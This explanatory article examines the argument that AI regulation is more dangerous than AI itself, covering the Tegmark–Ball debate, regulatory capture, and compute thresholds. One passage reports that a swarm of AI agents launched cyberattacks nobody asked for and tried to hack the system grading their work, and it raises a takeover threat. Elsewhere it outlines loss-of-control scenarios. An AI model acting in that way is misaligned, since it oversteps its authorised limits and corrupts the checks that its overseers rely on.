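# The claim that regulating AI is more dangerous than AI itself

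## What the claim says and which rules it is about

The claim that regulating AI is more dangerous than AI itself is a reply to people who want governments to restrict advanced AI because it might end in catastrophe. Its proponents argue that safety rules would do more expected harm (harm weighted by its probability) than the AI risks they are meant to reduce. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, gave a short version of the claim in November 2025 in *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, a debate hosted by Liron Shapira on the podcast Doom Debates. His opponent, the MIT professor Max Tegmark, wanted a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that does everything far better than people do. When Shapira asked Ball which outcome he feared most, he answered, "Basically tyranny." He had just said that some kinds of regulation make such an outcome "substantially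 likelier", and named licensing, under which nobody may train or release a model until an authority permits it.

Tegmark's worst fear is also a loss of control over the future, but to machines instead of a small class of people. So the two men were comparing similar dangers, but they disagreed about how likely each one is and how a given rule would change those odds.

The rules in question apply to AI models. A model like the ones behind ChatGPT is a very large mathematical function whose behavior depends on billions of numbers, called parameters or weights. During training, computers run the function on enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjust the weights to improve the output. The amount of computing this takes, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP), is the model's training compute. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so some laws use a compute threshold,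 an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. GPT-4 was a frontier model in 2023 but is not one now. Lawmakers have the most trouble with the "general-purpose" part, because one model can draft a contract, fix a program or answer a question about viruses, and nobody can list all its uses in advance. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, compares such a model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot guarantee that no buyer will use it to do harm.

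A model's trained parameters, called weights, are stored in a file. A company can keep the file on its own servers and let customers send in questions, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, or it can publish the file. A model with published weights is called an open-weight model, and anyone can download, run and modify it. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the publisher cannot retrieve the copies.

The strictest rules respond to a worry about extinction, which Tegmark set out in the debate. He argued that a brain is a kind of computer, and that no law of physics prevents people from building computers that beat it at every task. Such machines could do AI research to design better versions of themselves, and run the mines and robot factories that make more of them. By then they would not need people, and nobody yet knows how to make sure they would still do what people want, which researchers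 call the control problem or the alignment problem. Tegmark doubts that the usual way of regulating would work. Societies brought in seatbelts and speed limits after people had died in cars, but he thinks the first mistake with superintelligence may leave nobody alive to correct it. Some rules also aim at catastrophes short of extinction, such as a pandemic that somebody engineers with a model's help, and Ball takes those much more seriously than the risk of extinction.

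### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that regulation is worse than the risk can mean at least three different things.

The weakest version of the claim is that safety rules have costs. Ball said of Tegmark's proposal that "there are huge costs associated with a regulatory regime of that kind". Almost everyone accepts some version of this. When Ball asked whether a panel of union representatives and other interested parties could really block a useful model because it might displace workers, Tegmark agreed that it could.

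A stronger version of the claim is that regulating AI does more harm than good. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in technology companies, argues for this version in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023). He calls the idea of AI deciding to kill humanity a category error, which would mean that rules against it prevent nothing. He accepts that criminals and terrorists will use AI, but he writes that stopping the technology from spreading to them would take such oppression that "we would not have a society left to protect".

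The strongest version of the claim is that the rules make catastrophe more likely. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and teacher, thinks that strict rules on model development "could make things much worse" even if AI turns out to be a catastrophic threat, because they would concentrate power. Ball also thought it very possible that an approval regime would be "worse for safety".

A hypothetical example shows why these versions should be kept apart. Suppose that unregulated AI carries an expected harm of 100 units, and that a rule would cut this to 80 but cause 30 units of other harm, such as delayed medicines and lost competition. The rule fails because it causes more harm than it prevents. But 30 is well short of 100, so regulating is still much less dangerous than AI. Taken literally, the comparative claim requires the rule to cause more than 100 units of harm, which is far more than a critic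 needs to show to reject it. In the strongest version, the rule raises the expected harm from AI itself to, say, 110, so it fails even if it causes no other harm. Only this version is likely to persuade someone who thinks extinction outweighs everything else, because that person can accept the 30 units of other harm and still support the rule.

The strongest version of the claim can use "catastrophe" in two senses. Howard argues, as Ball mostly does, that rules make rule by a few more likely, perhaps with lock-in, a bad political or social order that becomes practically impossible to undo. That is a different catastrophe from the one the rules are meant to prevent, which only Ball's remark about safety addresses. Adding the two kinds together requires deciding how bad a permanent tyranny is compared with extinction. When Shapira asked for each man's p(doom), a person's stated probability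 that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, Tegmark asked whether "a permanent 1984" would count. Ball then gave a figure for AI systems taking control and killing large numbers of people, which did not include tyranny.

Speakers also switch between stronger and weaker versions of the claim within minutes. Shortly after the remark about safety, Ball said that the evidence does not yet show that the benefits of an approval regime would justify its drawbacks. This point is about the burden of proof, and it is weaker than saying that the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. Someone could accept it today and change their mind after the next bad incident.

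### The rules, from mildest to strictest

The word "regulation" is at least as loose. Five kinds of rule come up repeatedly, and they differ most in whether anyone can stop a model before its release.

A transparency law is the mildest kind of rule. It makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents but requires no approval before release. Ball fears licensing but has backed a transparency law. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that Ball opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024, but supported its successor, SB 53, in 2025. His position shifted after he was impressed by the new "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before they answer.

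Liability applies after harm has occurred. Under American common law, developers already have to pay for harm caused by their recklessness or gross negligence. Ball prefers liability as the first response to a new technology, but he concedes that it handles the worst cases badly. If someone used a model to start a pandemic that did a hundred trillion dollars of damage, the lawsuits would bankrupt OpenAI and leave most of the loss uncovered. Tegmark asked, "Who do they pay if we're all extinct?", and Ball granted that liability does not help in that case.

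Mandatory audits require a developer to let in outside inspectors, who check whether it is following its safety plan. An inspector can report a failure, and a penalty may follow, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

Licensing takes that decision away. Tegmark calls his version an "FDA for AI", after the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Companies would bring quantitative evidence of harms and benefits to independent experts with no money at stake, who would approve or reject the system. He would be happy to start by requiring only a good quantitative case that the system will not overthrow the US government. Ball said that if the Supreme Court had to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, the outcome would not particularly concern him, although he would not support such a law. He objects mainly because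 he expects democratic politics to add questions about jobs, the economy and whatever else established interests want to protect, until the licensing body is blocking models that nobody thinks would take over anything. A critic who distrusts regulators less than Ball does could accept Tegmark's single requirement and refuse the rest.

The strictest proposal is a ban on building superintelligence, with a treaty to hold other countries to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition until the work has strong public support and there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, asks governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. That September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar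 announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill for a national ban.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. A year earlier, Ball had made a similar point about bans in general, arguing that any legal definition of superintelligence will probably cover systems that people want, such as one that solves the open problems of mathematics. This is a serious problem for a ban, but not for a transparency law, which needs no definition of superintelligence. Tegmark says that his licensing scheme needs none either, because the regulator would define the unacceptable harms and the company would have to show that its system avoids them.

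A person can oppose one AI rule and support others. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026) that the bill goes too far, and he particularly objects to a permanent ban by one country alone. In the same piece, he says that the United States certainly needs an AI agency and may need a temporary pause, perhaps for several years.

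The critics differ on which kinds of rules they oppose, as well as on severity. Howard judges rules by what they regulate. He opposes any rule that tries to make the model itself safe while a developer is building it, especially licensing. But he supports rules on high-risk uses such as medicine, and he wants people to disclose when they connect an AI system to sensitive infrastructure. Some of those connections would first need safety checks and audits. Andreessen wants no regulatory barriers to open-source AI, and he thinks existing criminal law already covers every bad use anyone has proposed. If a new one appeared, he would ban it.

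### Who has made the claim, and where

Much of the public argument dates from the middle of 2023. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, urged a Senate subcommittee to regulate AI. Andreessen's essay followed in June. According to *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023), he later explained that he wrote the 7,000-word essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels and was driving demands for new laws. He questioned whether fear of AI justified any of those laws, and warned that large companies would use them to protect themselves from competitors.

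Howard's July essay had a narrower target. He was answering the European Parliament's version of the EU's AI Act and a white paper called *Frontier AI Regulation*, many of whose authors had connections to OpenAI and Google. Both proposed standards for developing models and a way to enforce them.

George Hotz, a programmer famous for breaking the locks on the iPhone, then debated Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, live. In the same year he also debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers to argue that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Hotz is an odd ally for Andreessen, since he agrees that intelligence is dangerous and that machines will pass the human level. He and Leahy disagreed about who should have superintelligence. Hotz feared a small group that held it alone, and wanted everyone to have access. Leahy replied that until somebody solves the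 alignment problem, no group of any size will control such a machine.

In early 2024 Leahy debated Guillaume Verdon, a physicist better known online as Beff Jezos. Verdon helped found effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology and growth to advance as fast as possible. They argued over whether a society may limit technological competition, and who would enforce the limits.

In November 2025, Tegmark and Ball debated whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public wants it, a formal motion taken from the Future of Life Institute's statement. By then the side critical of regulation had shifted its position. Ball had told Wiblin that September that he put the chance of general superintelligence within 20 years at 80–90% and regarded AI-assisted bioweapons as a real threat. But his p(doom) was about 0.01%, while Tegmark thought it more than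 90% likely that humans would lose control if nothing like an FDA for AI existed. Shapira concluded that their policy disagreement followed entirely from those two numbers, and that they would propose similar policies if their estimates met at 25% or 40%. That conclusion may be hasty, because Ball also believes that licensing makes tyranny more likely. A higher p(doom) would give him a reason to accept that danger, but it would not reduce the danger.

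Ball returned to the subject in April 2026 with Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI two years earlier after losing hope that the company would handle advanced AI responsibly. They discussed whether it was time for government to regulate, or whether the market and the heads of technology companies would do better. Boeree (2026) explains in *Anti-Debate* that, after some ordinary debate, each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own, and then look for common ground. They already had some from 2024, when they appeared together on Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections* to discuss what AI companies should have to disclose and how the law should protect employees who speak out.

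## Do safety rules protect the largest companies?

When Andreessen warned that large companies would use AI laws against their competitors, he was applying an old economic theory called regulatory capture. Capture occurs when regulation is steered towards the interests of those it regulates, or of another organised group, at the public's expense. Applied to AI safety, the theory holds that rules will over time come to suit large developers and keep others out, for two reasons. Large developers can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, because much of that cost is the same whatever the developer's size. The officials who write and enforce the rules also know less about the technology than the large developers do, and depend on them for advice.

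Suppose a law requires every developer to write a safety plan, hire an outside auditor and retain specialist lawyers, and that this costs each of them $5 million a year. A developer with revenue of $20 million would spend 25% of it on compliance, while one with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.05%. The large company might even welcome the law if spending $5 million removed a competitor that would have taken $50 million of its sales.

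Whether safety rules protect the largest companies depends on who has to comply. If the law exempts small developers, they pay nothing. For a newcomer that wants to build a frontier model, compliance is a small expense compared with training. If a training run costs $1 billion, compliance adds half a percent. Licensing is harder on newcomers than other rules with the same compliance cost, because they also have to wait for approval. A start-up with enough cash for a year may not survive a nine-month review, even if the review is free.

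### Stigler, Baptists and bootleggers

The economist George Stigler gave capture theory its classic form in 1971. People had usually explained regulation as an attempt to protect the public from monopolies and other market failures. Stigler thought that industries, as a rule, acquire their regulation and benefit most from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal article sceptical of new AI laws, takes up this claim. Stigler argued that established firms often prefer control over entry to a cash subsidy, because a subsidy attracts new firms that take a share of the money. Established firms tend to get their way because a few companies with millions at stake will pay for lobbyists, while millions of customers won't do the same over a loss of a few dollars each.

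In 1983 another economist, Bruce Yandle, explained how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South campaigned on moral grounds for laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, gained from the same laws because the legal shops had to close. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the ban, so the bootleggers could profit without defending it in public or working with the Baptists.

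Andreessen sets the story during national Prohibition in the 1920s and applies it to AI. His Baptists sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity. His bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if the government approved a few AI vendors and shut out start-ups and open-source developers. He adds that some apparent Baptists are bootleggers, because universities, think tanks and activist groups pay them to attack AI. R Street, a think tank that favours free markets, also casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists.

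Andreessen thinks the bootleggers usually win, and his main example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010. Its supporters promised it would end "too big to fail" banks, but he writes that the large banks co-opted the law and are now much larger. The example is weaker than he suggests, because banks had been merging for decades before 2010 and several of the largest bought failing rivals during the financial crisis. Their later size therefore does not show what the law did.

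He also concedes that a person's motives do not settle whether they are right. A bootlegger may profit from a rule that is still worth having. Andreessen has a financial interest too, because his firm invests in companies that AI laws would affect.

Metcalf applied the theory to AI in 2025, arguing that AI safety rules are especially open to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* gives the reasons as rapid innovation, information asymmetry and concentrated resources. A regulator whose knowledge goes out of date every few months has to keep asking the companies what their models can do. The companies know far more about those models than any outsider, and a handful of them hold most of the money, computing power and talent.

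These are good reasons to expect companies to influence the rules, but they do not show in which direction. A company that knows more than its regulator can use that advantage to argue for a test that only it can pass or, just as easily, to argue that no test is necessary.

### What the experts saw

The most detailed evidence on this question comes from *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewees included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people at think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States and Europe. None worked at the time for a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed them a table of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which ones mattered most in AI.

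The researchers counted something as capture only if industry influence produced a policy that went against the public interest. Lobbying that fails is not capture on this definition, and neither is lobbying that leads to a good law. These are the channels that experts named most often:

| Channel of influence | What companies do | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Shape which risks and which kinds of rule policymakers discuss | 15 |
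| Advocacy | Meet officials, hold dinners and briefings, lobby through trade associations | 13 |
| Academic capture | Fund research and supply the computing it needs | 10 |
| Information management | Withhold facts about models, or release only flattering ones | 9 |
| Status | Trade on officials' respect for engineers and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsor articles and events, build ties with journalists | 7 |

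Only four experts thought that donations and gifts already mattered much. Most of the influence the interviewees described was subtler. A former congressional staffer said that companies like to fight "in the technical weeds", where they have all the statistics and everyone else argues on their terms. Another interviewee recalled asking a small group of people at an AI ethics conference, all very critical of corporate influence, whether they had ever had ties to the AI company DeepMind, and said that a large share had.

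The counts measure which channels the experts considered important, not how often companies got what they wanted. The sample was small and not random, and at the time no authority in the United States, Britain or the EU was enforcing any rules on general-purpose AI. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy was already captured.

Most of them feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none at all, which is the opposite of what Andreessen fears. Only three raised the use of AI policy to affect competition. One said that building regulatory barriers to entry "just simply doesn't apply when we're talking about billion-dollar training runs". Another said that AI companies were not yet seeking such barriers because they had not commercialised their products. That reason no longer holds, since by September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had reported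 two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

### Capture by threatened professions

Ball also worries about capture, but he doubts that the technology companies are the main danger. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he writes that their industry has been "remarkably unlikely to lobby for regulatory moats" in recent decades. He is more concerned about the white-collar groups whose work AI threatens, such as teachers, doctors, lawyers, financial firms and media companies, which include some of the most powerful interest groups in American politics. A single agency with authority over all frontier models would give them all a place to apply pressure. They could ask it to slow AI down, or to make a licensed professional check any AI output that competes with the profession's own work. Ball cites a Nevada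 bill as an example of such a requirement. The pattern fits Stigler's work, which covered the licensing of occupations as well as the regulation of companies.

This is why Ball, in the debate that Shapira hosted, worried little about a Supreme Court vote on takeover risk but did worry about a panel of union representatives and other stakeholders. If a future GPT-7 were safe and very useful but displaced some workers, Ball expects that none of the nine justices would think it likely to take over the world. The panel might well block it, because it would have a much wider question to answer and members with jobs to protect.

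Tegmark granted the point. He had talked to many early signatories of the statement against superintelligence and found that they wanted quite different things. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders feared that workers would come to depend on handouts, and religious leaders worried about human dignity. Tegmark answered that whether to have safety standards is a separate question from what to put in them.

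Tegmark would start with a single requirement, about overthrowing the government, but Ball expects any such mandate to widen. A legislature could write the requirement into the statute, and courts could keep the agency within it, but a later legislature could still add to it. So the two men disagree partly about future politics, and neither offered much evidence for his prediction.

In Ball's example, blocking GPT-7 to save jobs counts as capture only if it harms the public overall, and people disagree about whether it would. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the experts named 14 goals, including innovation and economic security. Ball accepts that threatened groups have a right to argue their case, but he wants them to argue it before elected legislators, who can openly weigh jobs against cheaper services, rather than before an agency that presents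 its decisions as technical.

### What the companies asked for

If safety rules protect large companies, we would expect those companies to lobby for them, and some have. In the Senate testimony that preceded Andreessen's essay, Altman proposed a new agency that would set safety standards and license the most capable models. This fits Andreessen's theory well. But a year later OpenAI opposed SB 1047, even though that bill didn't require a licence.

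The wider record suggests that industry has mostly lobbied against regulation. Wei and colleagues cite figures showing that the number of lobbyists working on AI in the United States rose by 120% in 2023, and that industry hired 85% of them. A congressional staffer told the researchers that trade associations generally lobbied against any rules for general-purpose AI. The researchers also found that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. In Europe, companies tried to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and raise its compute thresholds so that fewer models would face the strictest duties. Small companies also lobbied. Cédric O, a former government official and co-founder of the French start-up Mistral, pressed for a provision that would have exempted the company.

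In 2023 Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. One interviewee said that many elected officials took this as opposition to any regulation of general-purpose AI. Another mentioned a trade association that had spent $25 million on advertisements about the benefits of AI. Wei and colleagues question the sincerity of some corporate complaints about regulatory capture, including Andreessen's.

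Large companies sometimes have a reason to want rules. A former congressional staffer pointed out that a company can ask the government to make its existing practices compulsory. The company then faces few new costs, while its competitors have to catch up.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive made a proposal that could fit this description. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its next generation, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months.

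Amodei's plan starts with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have the same access as employees and check whether a company keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies. Next, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei had already complained about the slowness of politics in his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which compares political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's talking tree, who needs a day to say hello.

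Altman and Elon Musk soon endorsed the September plan, but critics still objected. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, writes that "frontier" sounds like statesmanship and "functions like a moat". Dave Karpf, who has spent years critiquing technology executives' manifestos, makes a more careful case. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and is about to sell shares. His newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the sale. Karpf's objection does not depend on Amodei lying. Even a sincere executive has shareholders, and Karpf considers that reason enough not to rely on the industry to restrain itself.

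Amodei mentions the charge of regulatory capture in the essay. He also writes that coordinated pacing would let developers do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which is roughly what his critics suspect. The essay alone cannot settle the matter, because an executive could have written it out of either worry or calculation. Actions that put the company at a disadvantage are better evidence of motive. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model, the longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. No law forced its competitors to do the same. That counts against the idea that the whole campaign is meant to shield Anthropic from competition, although a short delay hurts the company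 in the lead less than it would hurt the others.

The requirement for embedded evaluators would also be a strange way to protect the largest companies, because it would mainly bind OpenAI, Google and a few others of similar size. The agreement on pace is more worrying. Competition authorities tend to see a cartel when competitors agree on how fast to improve their products, and Amodei concedes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult and would need government support. One proposed solution is an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation. An exemption that covered only test results and incident reports would leave the companies competing on everything else. But if it also covered the timing of new models, the leaders could decide together when anyone gets a better product, and Andreessen's phrase "cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" would be fair. Ball suggests limiting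 this danger by having companies pass safety information through the government or a private third party instead of dealing with each other directly.

In any case, Washington did not close the industry to new competitors. The White House commitment of September 2026 left audits to the companies themselves. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) objected that same month both to Trump's view that no regulation was necessary and to letting Anthropic and OpenAI design the solution.

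### Strict rules or weak ones?

So far, then, AI companies seem to have used their influence mostly to get weaker rules. To give some idea of how widespread that influence is, AIAL's *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* checked 100 news articles about the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits for 27 known patterns of corporate capture, and found 249 cases. Because the count comes from news coverage of four events, it shows how often reporters described such behavior rather than how often it changed a law.

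Safety work can help companies avoid regulation. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) examine privacy tools, model evaluations and alignment techniques that companies present as answers to public concerns. They argue that these can also work as legal strategy, for instance by moving a company's data operations outside the reach of existing law. This reverses Andreessen's story, in which the Baptists provide cover for companies that want regulation. Tegmark likewise told Ball that letting companies build superintelligence without the safety checks other industries face would be "the most spectacular corporate welfare".

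This evidence comes from disputes over proposals, voluntary promises and fairly mild rules. It gives critics little reason to fear that a transparency law will protect the largest companies, but it is a much poorer guide to the effects of licensing. Stigler's theory is largely about control over entry, which a licensing agency would have. Companies that now fight disclosure rules might come to support licensing once they held a licence.

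Weak rules can also do harm. *The backfiring effect of weak AI safety regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2026) presents a mathematical model with two kinds of company, one that develops a base model and one that adapts it for a particular use. A badly designed minimum requirement can lower overall safety in this setting. If the law makes the adapting company invest in safety, the developer can spend less on it and rely on the other's work. One of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues described industry seeking this arrangement, with duties for the companies that deploy AI and none for those that develop it. Better-designed rules in the mathematical model raised safety and left both companies better off.

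*Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on regulation by competing private bodies, describes another way a captured rule can be worse than no rule. Policymakers may believe they have dealt with the problem and fail to act when it matters most. Both mechanisms would support the strongest version of the comparative claim, that rules make catastrophe more likely. But they are arguments against weak or badly aimed rules, and someone who accepts them could reasonably ask for stricter ones, so Andreessen could not use these arguments without giving up his conclusion.

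### Making capture harder

Wei and colleagues recommend research funding from outside industry and more technical expertise inside government, so that officials depend less on the companies. They also want advocacy groups to have a say before anyone drafts a law, because early choices about framing are hard to undo. Stricter ethics rules could limit the movement of staff between government and industry, though governments need people who know the technology. Most of the experts doubted that disclosing lobbying would be enough, and many thought little could be done about officials' admiration for the people they regulate.

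Independent auditors are a popular remedy. Amodei's version is embedded evaluators, whom he compares to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties, and METR, the nonprofit evaluator that Amodei names, has no such power behind it. Auditors can also grow close to the companies they inspect. They go to the same conferences, as one expert told Wei and colleagues, and may depend on the companies for future work.

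Ball proposes dividing the regulator's job among several private bodies, which the government would authorise and oversee, to certify frontier developers. Developers that chose to join would have to meet a higher standard of care, and in return the law would protect them from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Because several bodies would compete, no profession could stop AI by capturing a single agency.

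*Both eyes open* likewise suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one public agency, but it offers no solution to capture and leaves capture out of its formal model. With many regulators, however, developers could choose the most lenient one. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities and could take their business elsewhere. Ball proposes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but the government would have to enforce them, so officials would still need to know enough about AI to tell a strict certifier from a lax one.

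## Can a compute threshold keep the rules narrow?

Compliance costs do little harm to competition if only the richest developers have to pay them. Lawmakers have mostly tried to arrange this with compute thresholds. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, and developers know roughly how much computing a training run will take before they start it. A start-up using a thousandth of the computing specified in the law can tell that the rules don't apply to it, without an official having to decide whether its model is dangerous.

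### How to count training compute

A developer can estimate training compute by multiplying six by the number of parameters and the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the sum is:

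6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, above which the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties. It is well below 10^26, the threshold in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked.

Nobody outside the companies has an exact count of the models above each line, because most leading developers no longer publish their training compute. The research group Epoch AI estimated that more than 30 models had passed 10^25 by June 2025. About two more were appearing each month, and at that rate the total would pass 60 by the end of 2026. Far fewer models, including Grok 3 from Elon Musk's xAI, had passed 10^26, and they came from a handful of companies with billions of dollars to spend.

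So the higher line kept the rules narrow, at least at first, but more models cross both lines each year as training budgets grow. Kumar and Manning (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Many of these will be ordinary commercial models, well behind the frontier of their day.

### Fixed or lowered

Ball told 80,000 Hours that compute thresholds will "age really poorly" and that people will regret using them. He supports SB 53 even though he failed to get its threshold removed.

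The main reason to agree with him is that training keeps getting more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012. That is close to a threefold improvement each year. At a full threefold, the improvement over five years would be 243-fold, and a capability that once took 10^26 FLOP would take about 4 × 10^23, slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

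The halving time could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 14 months, which makes a large difference after five years. The costs below assume a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. At that speed and price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million.

| Efficiency gain per year | Compute for the same capability after five years | Cost of renting the chips |
|---|---|---|
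| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10^24 FLOP | $7 million |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^23 FLOP | $600,000 |
| 5.3-fold | 2 × 10^22 FLOP | $30,000 |

Legislators who set the threshold at 10^26 because they feared what such a model could do now face developers who can build an equally dangerous model with far less compute. If they lower the threshold to 4 × 10^23 to cover those models, they also regulate university groups and small start-ups, which the threshold was supposed to spare.

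Something like this has already happened at the European line. In December 2024, five months after Llama 3.1 405B came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, which outperformed Llama on most standard tests. DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The same multiplication gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of Llama's compute and a third of the European line.

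However, small developers may gain less than the average. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that most of the measured improvement came from methods that help more as the training run gets larger, above all the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also found that progress for small models had been much slower than assumed. If that continues, the top row of the table is more accurate for a start-up than the middle one, and the legislators have longer to react.

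Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher" model, makes the problem worse. If the student has 8 billion parameters and learns from 10 billion tokens of the teacher's output, this stage takes about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or 1/200,000 of a 10^26 FLOP threshold. The student also needs ordinary training beforehand, and it usually stays weaker than its teacher. But in January 2025 DeepSeek published a student with 7 billion parameters that beat OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o at competition mathematics. A law could add the teacher's compute to the student's total, but this makes little sense if the student's developer just paid for the teacher's answers and had no part in training it.

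A threshold on training compute also ignores the compute a model uses when it runs. Writing each token takes about two operations per parameter, so Llama 3.1 405B could write 100 billion tokens of reasoning with about 8 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.2% of its training compute. Reasoning models rely on this extra compute, because the same weights give better answers when the model works on a problem for longer or tries it many times. These models moved Ball towards supporting SB 53 by convincing him that the risks were near, but the law's threshold measures this advance badly.

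### What a threshold can still do

The dilemma is less serious if the threshold is only meant to give officials early warning. Large developers benefit from better methods too, so they will normally reach a new capability years before a small developer can afford it. In the example with threefold gains, officials would have five years of test results and incident reports from the large companies before anyone could build an equivalent system for $600,000. They could use that time to strengthen defences elsewhere. Ball worked on one such defence in the Trump administration, a policy that requires DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for sequences that could belong to a pathogen.

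That helps with engineered viruses, but it is little comfort to someone who shares Tegmark's fear. Five years' warning that anyone will soon be able to build an uncontrollable superintelligence is useful only if somebody solves the control problem in that time.

Legislators can also let the threshold change over time. Kumar and Manning considered a threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run to date, and expected it to cover 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028. This would keep the law narrow, but older models would drop out of it while still as dangerous as before. The EU's approach is more flexible, because the European Commission can change the 10^25 threshold and can designate a model below it if other evidence suggests that the model is just as capable. This discretion gives companies a reason to lobby the Commission. Companies had already pressed for higher thresholds while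 the Act was still a draft.

### Regulating the company

Wiblin lists thresholds on a model's compute among the "wrong tools" that Ball fears premature regulation will lock in. Ball's alternative is to regulate companies instead of models. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this entity-based regulation in a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, with a company's spending on AI research and development as a possible trigger.

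A law could cover every company that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. OpenAI could not then escape it by training a more efficient model, distilling one, or shifting its computing from training models to running them. The law could also impose duties that aren't tied to a single model, such as protecting weights from spies or controlling what staff do with a system before its release. A small company would know it was exempt without calculating how much compute it had used.

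Revenue is easier to check than research spending but is a worse guide to which companies are developing advanced AI. A revenue threshold alone would miss a new laboratory with $3 billion from investors but no product or revenue, and would cover a supermarket chain that trains no models. SB 53 therefore applies its heaviest duties only to developers that have used more than 10^26 operations to train a model and belong to a group with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

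Entity-based regulation is probably the better way to keep the burden off small developers, but it still faces the dilemma because the law will not cover them. When a dangerous model costs $600,000 to train, a company that spends $2 million a year on research will be able to build one, and any test of company size that covers it will also cover thousands of harmless companies.

### Testing for the danger itself

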